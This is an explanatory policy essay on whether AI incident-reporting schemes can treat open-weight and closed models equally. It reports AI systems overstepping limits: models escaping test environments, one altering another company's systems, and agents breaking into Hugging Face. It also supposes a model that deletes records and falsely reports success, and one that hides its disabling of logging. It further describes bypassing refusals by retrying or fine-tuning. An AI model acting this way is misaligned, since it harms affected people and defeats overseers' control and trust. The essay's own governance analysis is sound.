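# Can one AI incident-sharing scheme treat open-weight and closed models equally?

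## Open-weight models, closed models and incident-sharing schemes

An AI incident-sharing scheme collects reports of AI systems that caused harm, or nearly did, and passes on the lessons. Other dangerous industries have run schemes like this for decades. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), which compares nine safety-critical industries, counts at least eight voluntary programmes that the US Federal Aviation Administration alone runs for people who work in aviation.

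AI incident-sharing schemes have to deal with both closed and open-weight models. A closed model stays on servers that its provider controls, and everyone else uses it through the provider's app or programming interface (API). An open-weight model is a file that anyone can download, run and change. Its developer may never learn who is using it or for what, which makes it hard to write one set of reporting rules for both kinds of model.

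Open-weight and closed models are now close in ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. A capability that worries regulators in a closed model this winter may therefore be available in a downloadable model by spring, and a scheme that relies on the provider to notice incidents would then have little information to work with.

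The lag is longer for hacking skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a research group's running record of the gap, put it at six to seven months in October 2026. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had measured four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

### Weights, and what publishing them changes

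A large language model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic that turns a piece of text into a prediction of what comes next. The weights are the numbers in that arithmetic. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes them as scaling the signals between the network's neurons and so determining, step by step, how an input becomes an output. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly to improve the output. The developer ends up with a file of weights, and anyone who has that file and the code describing the network's layout can run the model without the developer's help.

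Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights, which fill about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. Compressing each weight to half a byte still leaves about 1.4 terabytes, far more than a home computer can handle.

When a company keeps a model's weights private, every request reaches its servers, so it can log what people ask, filter questions and answers, ban accounts, fix a weak safeguard for all users at once, and withdraw the model. If it publishes the weights, it permanently loses these controls, as AISI points out, because people can copy the file, share it and run it on private machines that nobody monitors.

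Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, so some protection is built into the weights, but it is weak. When AISI ran hacking tests on two leading open-weight models in 2026, safeguards barely hindered the testers. One model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a task, and the testers got past that by trying again. Anyone with the weights can also train the refusals away. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, describes attacks that defeated methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge by training it further on as few as ten unrelated examples.

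Closed providers have less control than this contrast implies. Tse and colleagues note that providers still see little of what their customers build, and that customers who can fine-tune a hosted model (train it further on their own examples) can override its safeguards that way. Developers of open-weight models keep some influence. Moonshot left cybersecurity data out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, and the released version solved 81% of the problems on the company's internal hacking test, compared with 90.5% for an unrestricted version, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The licence requires any company that sells access to the model and takes in over $20 million a year to sign an agreement with Moonshot. But a licence does little to stop someone who ignores it in private, and people who upload altered copies often leave out the use restrictions.

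Moonshot also sells access to Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own API, where it can see customers' requests just as a closed provider can. "Open-weight" describes what a developer has released, not how a particular person uses the model.

"Open-weight" also differs from "open source", though the press often treats them as the same. Most open-weight releases leave out the training data and training code. Mozilla counted 16 notable open releases for a September 2026 report, and none came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

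### Staged and gated release

Developers have several options between a fully closed service and a public download. They can give vetted researchers supervised access, let only approved applicants download the weights, or widen access in stages and monitor the results at each stage. Tse and colleagues give Z.AI's GLM-5.3 as an example. Citing the risk of misuse, Z.AI first let selected security partners test the model in controlled settings, then opened it to more users and through an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

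Commercial release practices produce much the same sequence. Moonshot put Kimi K3.1 Pro on its API on 23 October 2026 and posted the weights on 4 November, so the model was effectively closed for twelve days. A scheme that classified models as open or closed only at launch would still have listed this one as closed after its weights were public.

A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time, but nobody can recall them once they are published. Gated downloads have the same weakness, because a single approved user can pass the file to someone else.

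### The supply chain: one model, four roles

An open-weight model may pass through several other parties between the company that trains it and the person who finally uses it, and each party knows something different about it. The recurring roles are the developer, who trains the model; the modifier, who changes it; the host, who distributes the weights or runs the model for others; and the deployer, who uses it in a product or task. The history of Composer 2, a coding model, involves all four.

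Moonshot, the developer, published the weights of an earlier model, Kimi K2.5, in January 2026. The modifier was Cursor, a US company that makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the company compared several base models on internal tests and picked Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters. Cursor first continued the model's general training on a large body of text, mostly code. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted coding tasks in a simulated version of the editor and training adjusted its weights according to how well each attempt worked.

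This second stage gave the model new skills but also unwanted habits. Cursor noticed that the model had started to leave long stretches of its private reasoning in code comments and sometimes stopped using any tool except the terminal. The company added further rewards to correct habits like these. Moonshot had no part in that training, so Cursor would be responsible for finding any faults that arose there.

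The host was Fireworks AI, which rents out computing for training and running models. In a statement that the software developer Willison (2026) copied to his blog on 20 March, Moonshot said that Cursor accessed Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks' platform under a commercial agreement. Cursor was also a deployer, since it offers Composer 2 inside its own editor. A software firm whose engineers use the agent on the firm's code is a deployer too. Cursor has not published Composer 2's weights, so a model that started as a public download reaches its users as a closed service.

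Suppose Composer 2 deletes a customer's database. The customer knows about the damage, and Cursor has a record of what the agent did, but Moonshot won't know about the incident unless someone tells it. If the cause lies in Kimi K2.5's original training, other products built on that model may have the same fault, a risk that Tse and colleagues list as the propagation of flaws. A report naming only "Composer 2" would not show that connection. Moonshot issued its statement because people were already reporting that Composer 2 was built on its model, so a customer filling in an incident form that month might well not have known.

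The chain can also be much shorter. If one person downloads a small model, alters it and runs it on a single machine, the only other party is the website that supplied the file. The strongest models are too large for this. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla recommends serving it on 64 or more specialised chips, as Tom's Hardware reported. Most people who use such a model therefore go through a host, which can see some of what a closed provider sees.

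### Incident, near miss and vulnerability

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or could have done so but did not. Wei and Heim call the first kind a harm event and the second a near miss. They place both at the end of a sequence that starts with a hazard, a condition of the system that makes harm possible. The hazard becomes a "situation" when the system interacts with the outside world, and an incident may follow. In the Composer 2 example, a tendency to run destructive commands would be the hazard, and connecting the agent to a live database would create the situation. If the agent then ran a destructive command that failed because its account lacked permission, that would be a near miss.

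The AI Incident Database, a public collection that accepts submissions from anyone, counts near misses as incidents. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) gives the example of Uber's self-driving cars running red lights. The database has a separate category, "issue", for a danger that has not yet led to any event, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses the word "hazard" for much the same thing. Laws tend to be narrower, and most apply only after actual harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found no agreed definition across the regulations and databases it compared.

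A vulnerability is a weakness in a system that somebody could exploit. An incident is an event, and a vulnerability can exist for years without leading to one. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), a classification of AI security incidents, observes that such incidents usually exploit an existing vulnerability. Typical examples for AI are jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards, and data poisoning, where an attacker plants harmful examples in the training data.

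Vulnerability reports work differently from harm reports. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) explains that safety work protects outsiders from the AI system, while security work protects the system from malicious outsiders and so needs more information about the attacker. Security reporting also assumes that the flaw will be fixed. This is usually possible for a closed model, because the provider can fix the flaw before making it public. With an open-weight model, a public report may alert attackers to a flaw in thousands of copies that nobody can reach to fix.

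### Sharing, reporting and responding

People in the field use "information sharing", "incident reporting" and "incident response" loosely. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, distinguishes the three in its issue brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026).

Information sharing is continuous. Companies, researchers and governments exchange findings about threats and weaknesses with one another before anything has gone wrong. This depends on trust, because participants hold back if they fear that what they share will lead to a fine or a lawsuit. In incident reporting, a company notifies a public authority of a specific event that meets a set definition, usually because the law requires it, and information flows mostly one way. Incident response means containing the damage and recovering from it, often within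 hours.

The Frontier Model Forum warns against combining voluntary sharing between companies with mandatory incident reporting. It argues that companies would stop telling competitors about new jailbreaks if doing so automatically triggered a legal duty to report them. It would also leave most near misses to voluntary channels, so that minor alarms do not swamp the authorities. The Forum's members would bear the reporting duties, so narrow definitions suit them. But Wei and Heim's findings support its main concern. They found that systems meant both to produce safety lessons and to hold companies responsible are rare in practice, because the prospect of a penalty discourages voluntary reports.

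The Forum's scheme suits open-weight models less well than closed ones. In the brief, the affected developer's own engineers, lawyers and security staff should lead the response. But when the model is running on a third party's server, the developer may have nothing on its own systems to contain and no access to that server. The three-way split also has no obvious category for a public database. Reports arrive there after the event, as in incident reporting, but anyone can submit them and they don't go to an authority.

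### The main schemes in late 2026

| Scheme | Who runs it | Who reports | Voluntary? | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | A non-governmental project with its own editors | Anyone | Yes | Running |
| OECD AI Incidents Monitor | The OECD | Nobody directly; software gathers news stories | No reporting duty | Running since 2023 |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | The Forum | Its member companies, to one another | Yes | Running since March 2025 |
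| EU AI Act | The European Commission and national authorities | Providers of AI systems and of the riskiest general-purpose models | No | In force; duties apply in phases |
| California SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Developers of frontier models | No | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | New York State | Large frontier developers | No | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
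| Illinois SB 315 | The State of Illinois | Large frontier developers | No | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |

The three state laws face federal opposition. A December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws, and the White House has asked Congress for a national law that would override them, according to CSIS.

The list includes both databases and laws. The databases can record any event that somebody notices, whatever model was involved, but they depend largely on press coverage and volunteers. Wei and Heim observe that most of the AI Incident Database's top contributors come from civil society, and that the independent databases often lack the detail people would need to learn from an event. The laws can require that detail, but from a smaller group. According to CSIS, both SB 53 and the RAISE Act impose duties only on model developers, so a company that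 only hosts a model doesn't have to report under either.

Some proposals for new schemes have deferred the question of open-weight models. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that AI providers notify a government agency about dangerous events. A footnote excludes open-weight models from the paper's scope but suggests that the duty to notify might fall on whoever hosts them.

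## What equal treatment could mean, and the arguments over it

"Equal treatment" can mean identical rules, an equal burden or equal coverage, so people can disagree about whether a scheme is fair. For example, a scheme might require developers to report incidents with closed models, and hosts to report incidents with open-weight ones. Many people would call that fair despite the different rules, but others would object that a fair scheme has the same rules for both.

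### Three meanings of equal treatment

Equal treatment could mean identical rules, with the same definitions, deadlines and forms for every model. A law that gave every developer 15 days to report would meet this standard, and anyone could confirm that by reading the law.

Equal burden means duties of comparable cost and feasibility for every developer. Feasibility matters because a developer cannot search the logs of a private computer it doesn't know about, however much it spends. Regulators already have a related principle, proportionality, under which they should prefer the less burdensome of two equally effective measures. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) applies it to safety tests of models and recommends that researchers record both how effective and how burdensome each test is. The same comparison for incident reports would require an estimate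 of how many incidents each duty leads developers to report.

Equal coverage means that comparable incidents have the same chance of reaching the scheme, whoever reports them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that following open models through their distribution channels can track their effects when their developers may be ill-equipped to do so. Closed developers also disclose little about downstream effects. The same report cites a 2024 index of developers' transparency in which downstream impact was the weakest area, with an average score of 15%. Wider coverage also costs money, and Sidhu and colleagues note that a broader reporting duty may add work for the authorities that read the reports as well as for those who write them.

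Even-handed operation means that the operator applies its rules on access, confidentiality, analysis and publication without favouring either kind of developer. This is separate from whether the rules are identical. A biased operator could apply identical rules and still name open-weight developers in public while keeping closed developers anonymous. An operator with separate rules for the two could apply both sets with the same care.

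### One model, released twice

If a developer releases the same model both as a service on its own servers and as weights to download, the developer's size, country and training methods are the same in both cases, so any difference in treatment must come from the form of release. Real releases can come close to this. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, in which the AI company Thinking Machines explains its release policy, describes taking a model from limited API access to monitored general availability and then to open weights.

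Suppose that when a user asks the model to tidy a set of files, it sometimes deletes records it should keep and then reports success. This happens 100 times in a month on the hosted service and 100 times on downloaded copies. The invented figures below illustrate how many of those incidents might reach a scheme under four different rules.

| Rule | Reports from the hosted service | Reports from downloaded copies | Kind of equality achieved |
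|---|---|---|---|
| The developer reports every incident it learns of | 80 | 5 | Identical rules |
| The developer spends four weeks of staff time looking for incidents with each version | 80 | 20 | Identical rules and equal burden |
| The developer reports for the hosted service; hosts and business users report for the copies | 80 | 80 | Equal coverage |
| Anyone harmed can fill in a public form | 10 | 10 | All three |

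A duty to report known incidents is the same for both versions, and the developer can fully comply with it for each. But the developer can find most of the deletions on the hosted service by searching its logs, while it learns of one involving a downloaded copy only when the owner writes in. The reporting burden is also unequal. In this case it is heavier for the hosted service, which generates sixteen times as many reports.

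If the law also required monitoring, the heavier burden would shift to the open-weight release. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) argues that monitoring and control duties are disproportionate for open-weight developers, who cannot see or control later use, and implicitly favour closed models. Setting a fixed amount of staff time for each version removes that problem but leaves coverage uneven, because four weeks of reading forums and writing to hosts turns up fewer incidents than four weeks of searching logs. Involving hosts and business users could raise coverage, but they would bear the cost. Even then, 80 reports from the copies is an optimistic figure, because some copies run on private machines that no host or regulator can see.

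The public form achieves all three kinds of equality if people harmed by either version are equally likely to use it, but it misses 90% of the incidents. A scheme could also equalise coverage by throwing away most of the reports from the hosted service, which would help nobody.

Let C_h(p) be the cost of getting a share p of incidents with hosted models reported, and C_w(p) the cost of getting the same share reported for downloaded weights. Both costs rise with p. If C_w(p) is higher than C_h(p) at the level of coverage a scheme wants, equal coverage costs more for downloaded weights, and equal spending gives them lower coverage. A rule can equalise both coverage and spending only at a level of p where the two costs are the same.

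The scheme's purpose determines which kind of equality matters most. If the aim is to discover that the model deletes records, a few good reports from either the hosted or the downloaded version may be enough, because the weights are identical. If the aim is to penalise developers that let harm continue, an unequal burden is a more serious complaint. Low coverage of downloaded copies is most harmful when somebody introduces a fault after downloading the model, because that fault will never appear in the hosted service.

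### The argument for common rules

The case for putting both kinds of model under the same rules rests on three premises:

1. A model is dangerous because of what it can do, and the way its developer releases it does not change that.
2. Lessons from incidents with one kind of model help to make the other kind safer (see "What can be done once an incident is reported").
3. Exempting one kind gives developers a reason to choose that kind of release (see "Which developers must report, and what it costs them").

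Therefore, the argument concludes, both kinds should come under the same rules.

The fullest recent statement of this case concerns safety reviews. In August 2026 the White House told AI companies that its voluntary testing programme for advanced models would not cover open-weight ones, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. MacCarthy (2026), who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, objected in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. He opposes a general ban on open-weight models but argues that developers should have to reduce a model's risks to acceptable levels "regardless of whether they take a separate business decision" to publish the weights.

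MacCarthy's main example is Meta's Muse Spark. During cybersecurity testing of version 1.1, a closed model, an outside testing company misconfigured the test environment, and the model got onto the internet and altered another company's internal systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. MacCarthy thinks it makes no sense to excuse version 1.2 from the tests that version 1.1 had to undergo because of that plan. He also rejects the idea that only closed models misbehave in this way. Cybersecurity researchers reported that Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 had also escaped its test environment, though it did not break into anyone else's systems.

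MacCarthy also answers the objection that safety measures are pointless in a model whose users can remove them. He writes that people can strip safeguards from closed models too, by fine-tuning them or by distillation (training a new model on an existing model's outputs). In his view, the chance that someone will remove a safeguard is no reason to leave it out.

While a model is still in testing, its developer controls access and can keep full logs, whether or not it plans to publish the weights later. An identical duty to report testing incidents would therefore burden developers of open-weight and closed models about equally, and cover both kinds of model about equally well. Such a duty would fill a gap in current reporting. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) recounts how Hugging Face, the main public platform for open-weight models, disclosed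 on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the attack had come from its own models during an internal evaluation. The public first heard of the attack from the victim, even though the models were closed and fully under OpenAI's control.

The analogy is weaker after release. A safety review examines a model while its developer controls it, whereas an incident report depends on somebody noticing what a particular copy did. Writing about how to enforce a ban, MacCarthy points out that people who want a dangerous open-weight model would usually have to get it from a platform such as Hugging Face or run it on rented cloud servers, and that US law can reach those companies. A law that can require a host to remove a model can also require it to report incidents. This would bring open-weight models into the scheme, but under a rule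 that closed models don't need.

The evidence that lessons transfer between open-weight and closed models is encouraging but indirect. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) observes that developers of closed models often adopt safety techniques from open-weight models, and that improvements in closed systems often inform open research. Thinking Machines gives the example that researchers learned how shallow refusal training is because they could study open weights directly. They found, for instance, that refusals depend heavily on the first few words of an answer. These are exchanges of research findings, and incident reports contain different information that may transfer less well.

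If Meta could avoid a reporting duty by publishing a model's weights, it would have a reason to publish them. A different but similarly demanding duty would remove that incentive just as effectively as an identical one. The premise about release decisions therefore rules out exemptions but doesn't require identical rules, so forms, deadlines or reporters could differ.

Sorting models by capability would avoid the open/closed split. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) found that some of the ten most-downloaded text-generating models on Hugging Face were about 400 times larger than others. They propose tiers based on assessed risk, because a single "open-weight" category puts small, cheap models together with ones near the frontier. They also warn that one company can freely publish the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release openly.

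### The argument for separate rules

The opposing argument also has three premises:

1. Developers of open-weight models cannot see most of the use of their models (see "Who can detect and report an incident").
2. They cannot recall a release (see "What can be done once an incident is reported").
3. The same duty therefore costs them more than it costs closed developers, or is impossible for them to carry out (see "Which developers must report, and what it costs them").

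Therefore, open-weight models need rules of their own.

Hardly anyone disputes that open-weight developers lose sight and control of their models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the loss of control by comparing two OpenAI models. When outsiders found in 2025 that an update to the closed model GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the earlier version. It cannot do this with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which was being downloaded more than 3 million times a month. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter in support of open weights whose signatories include Nvidia, Meta, OpenAI and Hugging Face, concedes that developers cannot control released weights and that altered versions are difficult to trace.

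AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary, argues that closed developers can comply more easily with licensing, export controls and uncertain liability because they keep custody of their models. It warns that such rules would discourage open releases. Rules could therefore distort release decisions in either direction, since an exemption for open models may push developers towards publishing weights and an identical monitoring duty may push them towards keeping weights private. Yet the commentary accepts that governments could, if necessary, require frontier developers to obtain outside evaluations before release and share the findings. Its position on duties before release is therefore fairly close to MacCarthy's.

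Tse and colleagues describe in detail what separate treatment could involve. They start from a general six-stage risk framework for advanced AI, which runs from identifying risks to governing them. Many of its measures assume that the developer can restrict access, monitor use or reverse a release. Tse and colleagues go through the stages, identify where this assumption fails for open weights, and propose a substitute that doesn't depend on the developer's control.

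For models of intermediate risk, for example, the general framework relies on identity checks for users, filters on an API's inputs and outputs, and oversight of where the model runs. A developer that publishes the weights loses all three controls. The adapted version puts more safeguards before publication. Under it, developers filter dangerous material out of the training data, test what a skilled attacker could get out of the model by retraining it, and release the model in stages or with restricted access. After publication, the adapted version shifts identity checks and usage monitoring to hosting platforms and the businesses that deploy the model.

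Separate rules for open-weight models are not necessarily lighter. Tse and colleagues advise treating an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, but recommend only simplified evaluation and self-governance for releases well below the frontier. Z.AI publishes open-weight models, so it has a commercial interest in how governments regulate them, but the lower threshold would make it harder for the company to release its own strongest models.

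Because no one can watch downloaded copies of open-weight models, Tse and colleagues also suggest that developers infer what people may be doing with these models from abuse of comparable closed APIs. They recommend monitoring altered models on public platforms and setting up shared early-warning and incident-response arrangements too, but admit that these steps would not close the visibility gap. Still, if open-weight developers have to learn from abuse of closed services, the two kinds of developer need a way to exchange reports, even where their duties differ.

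*Responsibility follows control*, an essay from July 2026, proposes that each AI rule apply to whoever controls the decision in question. A reporting law could adopt that principle by requiring whoever runs a model to report the incidents they can observe. The wording would be the same for every model, but the duty would usually fall on the provider of a closed model and on a host or deployer of an open-weight one. The developer of an open-weight model would then have little to report from downloaded copies, which would lighten its burden but could leave it unaware of faults in the model.

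### Does open release add danger?

The argument for common rules began with the premise that a model's danger depends on what it can do, not on how its developer releases it. Whether this is true depends on the kind of danger.

The premise is false for deliberate misuse. AISI's findings on removable safeguards already suggest this, and Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. MacCarthy's own article describes a researcher at the nonprofit CivAI who asked an open-weight model how to make poliovirus in order to start a pandemic. The model answered because its guardrails had been removed. Capability still matters a great deal. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, jointly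 tested Kimi K3 and found it well behind the leading US models at offensive hacking. But its safeguards did not block the attacks it could carry out, so a weaker model that helps everyone may be more dangerous than a stronger one that refuses most attackers.

Tse and colleagues add that a malicious user doesn't need the skill to remove safeguards, since a professional team can do it once and republish the result. They expect the problem at the frontier to be concentrated among well-resourced groups, because running and retraining the largest models takes so much computing power and expertise. The R Street Institute, a think tank, raises a different objection in *Model Panic*. It asks whether restricting access to one provider's model controls a capability or only determines who can use it easily. If attackers can soon get the same help elsewhere, one more open release gives them little extra.

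Researchers call that added amount marginal risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as the extent to which a release increases risk to society beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) explains that OpenAI gave marginal risk more weight for its open-weight gpt-oss models than in earlier releases, because it would have no meaningful way to intervene afterwards. To assess that risk, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with three other open-weight models and with a version of its closed model o3 that does not refuse requests.

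Thinking Machines did something similar for its model Inkling. It ran its own tests, hired four outside organisations to probe the model, and trained a variant to comply with harmful requests. The variant gave no help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or hacking tasks beyond what existing open-weight models already provide. The company concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk.

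The weakness of these assessments is that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases can add up to a substantial one. If ten successive releases each made an attacker 5% more effective, the total increase would be 63%, though no single release might look material.

Marginal risk can help a developer decide whether to publish weights, but it is a poor guide to whether anyone should report an incident. A model that deletes a clinic's records does the same damage whether or not a similar model was already available. If open release makes misuse more likely, exempting open-weight models would also lose reports about the models whose misuse is hardest to stop. The higher likelihood of misuse would be a reason to design separate duties around it, not to remove all duties.

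Loss of control, meaning that an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot stop it, is a harder case. Tse and colleagues leave it out of their framework because they see "no substantial evidence" that open release makes it worse than closed release does, but they say they will add it if evidence appears. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise covers open weights under misuse and puts loss of control under a separate heading. The known escapes from test environments fit this view, since they involve both kinds of model. But they happened in tests, where someone could notice, so we can infer little from them about a modified model on a private server whose owner takes no precautions and which nobody else can shut down.

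Some writers think open release could even reduce the danger of losing control of AI. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, a 2025 essay, argues that open weights let outside researchers do safety work and make the public more aware of what AI can do. A commenter doubted the benefit, saying safety researchers had barely used the largest open-weight models. The author still estimates that open-weight models able to help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 deaths a year on average, mostly through a small chance of a pandemic. The arithmetic is loose, since the essay counts around 30 million Covid deaths, so raising the yearly chance of such a pandemic by 0.1 percentage points gives 30,000 expected deaths, and reaching 100,000 takes a rise of about 0.3 points. The author would switch to opposing open release once models could greatly speed up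 AI research or copy themselves and survive without human help.

Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a blog post from August 2026, also supports tolerating open-weight models, but for different reasons. It puts the best closed models about six months ahead of open-weight ones. If developers learn to keep their closed models under control, they will have that long to prepare for a dangerous open-weight successor. The post describes human misuse as more troubling, but predicts that governments will respond firmly after the first serious attack, before anything worse happens. That prediction depends on somebody recognising the early attacks and connecting them to an open-weight model. If such incidents rarely reach a scheme, governments may miss the warning that this argument depends on.

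## Which events count as incidents

An early attack with an open-weight model can be a warning to governments only if their definition of an incident covers it. The main legal definitions do not distinguish between open-weight and closed models, but some of their wording makes sense only while the developer holds every copy of the weights.

### California's critical safety incidents

California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models, the most capable ones, to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Sidhu and colleagues note that New York has adopted the same definition of these incidents, and Arnold and Llerena found identical wording in the Illinois law. In the preamble to *California SB 53* (2025),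 the California Legislature wrote that safety will depend partly on developers taking care in proportion to the foreseeable risks, a standard that does not depend on how they release a model.

The definition has four categories:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
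3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to provoke such behaviour, and it must show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The category for stolen weights covers almost nothing once a developer publishes them. Nobody can steal a file its owner is giving away, and a licence that allows changes authorises them. According to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. If someone had stolen the weights between those dates and used them to injure a person, Moonshot might have had to report it. The same crime committed with a copy downloaded in August would not fall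 under this category. A lawyer could argue that a person who ignores a licence's restrictions has altered the weights without authority, but that would stretch a rule about theft to cover breaches of contract.

Catastrophic harm is a more neutral test. Arnold and Llerena quote the threshold as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. SB 53 also requires the harm to arise from a frontier model giving expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A downloaded copy could do any of these. But if someone retrains a published model to remove its refusals and uses its help to make a biological weapon that kills 60 people, the category applies only if the altered copy still counts as the original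 developer's model, and the four categories don't specify whether it does.

"Loss of control" could mean that the developer loses control of the model or that whoever is running it does. The first meaning doesn't fit open-weight models after release, because their developers voluntarily give up control when they release them. The second fits downloaded copies well, but the developer that has to file the report may be the last to learn of the event.

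Deception is the only category that requires no actual harm, and it fits open-weight models worst because a downloaded copy is not under its developer's controls or monitoring. If a hospital ran Kimi K3 on its own servers and the model disabled the hospital's logging and hid this, it would be as alarming as a model deceiving Moonshot. But the category would not apply, because the model deceived a deployer rather than its developer. A closed model could also deceive a customer without triggering a report, but its provider monitors it while it runs on the provider's servers, so deception that extends to the provider can count.

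### The EU's serious incidents

Under the EU AI Act, an incident or malfunction of an AI system is a "serious incident" if it directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Near misses therefore do not count. The test is the same whether the system runs on a provider's servers or a private laptop, and the word "indirectly" leaves room for harm that comes about through a modifier or deployer.

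In practice, the fundamental-rights outcome applies less evenly to open-weight and closed models. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, the Commission's draft guidance would count only infringements that interfere significantly with rights on a large scale, such as discriminatory recruitment software. For example, 500 employers might screen applicants with the same biased model and each unfairly reject four people. If they all use the provider's API, the provider can find all 2,000 rejections in its records, but if each employer runs a downloaded copy, each sees only its own four and nobody sees the total. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem how to count incidents when harm from one model is spread over many separate deployments.

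For high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, Article 73 of the EU AI Act gives two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for any other serious incident. For general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the most capable models, Article 55 requires a report to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Commission accepts following the voluntary Code of Practice as a way to show compliance. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Code sets the same three deadlines and adds a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and the theft of weights.

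Once weights are public, only the reference to cyberattacks still applies. This matters most when a model copies its own weights. If a closed model copied its weights to an outside server, its provider would have five days to report. A published model that did the same would expose nothing secret, even though its operator might find it just as hard to shut down.

The Code's reporting form is also easier to complete for a hosted model. The provider must update its first report every four weeks and file a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident. The final report must include the outputs that led to the harm and the inputs behind them. A closed provider can look these up in its logs, while the developer of a downloaded model has to ask whoever ran it. The Code requires only what the provider knows, so an open-weight developer could comply with a report that omits most of this information.

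### The OECD's definition

Of the three definitions of an incident, the OECD's treats open-weight and closed models most equally. It covers events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, harm to property, communities or the environment, or violations of human, labour or intellectual property rights. Deliberate misuse of an altered copy of a model falls under "use", and an accident during testing falls under "development". The OECD can define incidents this broadly because nobody has to file a report under its definition.

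The table shows how far each category still works once a model's weights are public.

| Source | Event | Time to report | Application to a model with public weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York, Illinois | Theft or unauthorised alteration of weights, causing death or injury | 15 days in California, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | Almost none |
| California, New York, Illinois | Harm from a catastrophic risk | As above | Full, if an altered copy counts as the same model |
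| California, New York, Illinois | Loss of control, causing death or injury | As above | Depends on whose control the law means |
| California, New York, Illinois | Deceiving the developer to evade its controls | As above | Almost none outside the developer's own systems |
| EU AI Act | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Full |
| EU AI Act | Death | 10 days | Full |
| EU AI Act | Serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days | Full |
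| EU AI Act | Breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | Full, but scale is hard to establish across separate copies |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Cyberattacks only |
| OECD | Incident | None | Full |
| OECD | Hazard | None | Full |

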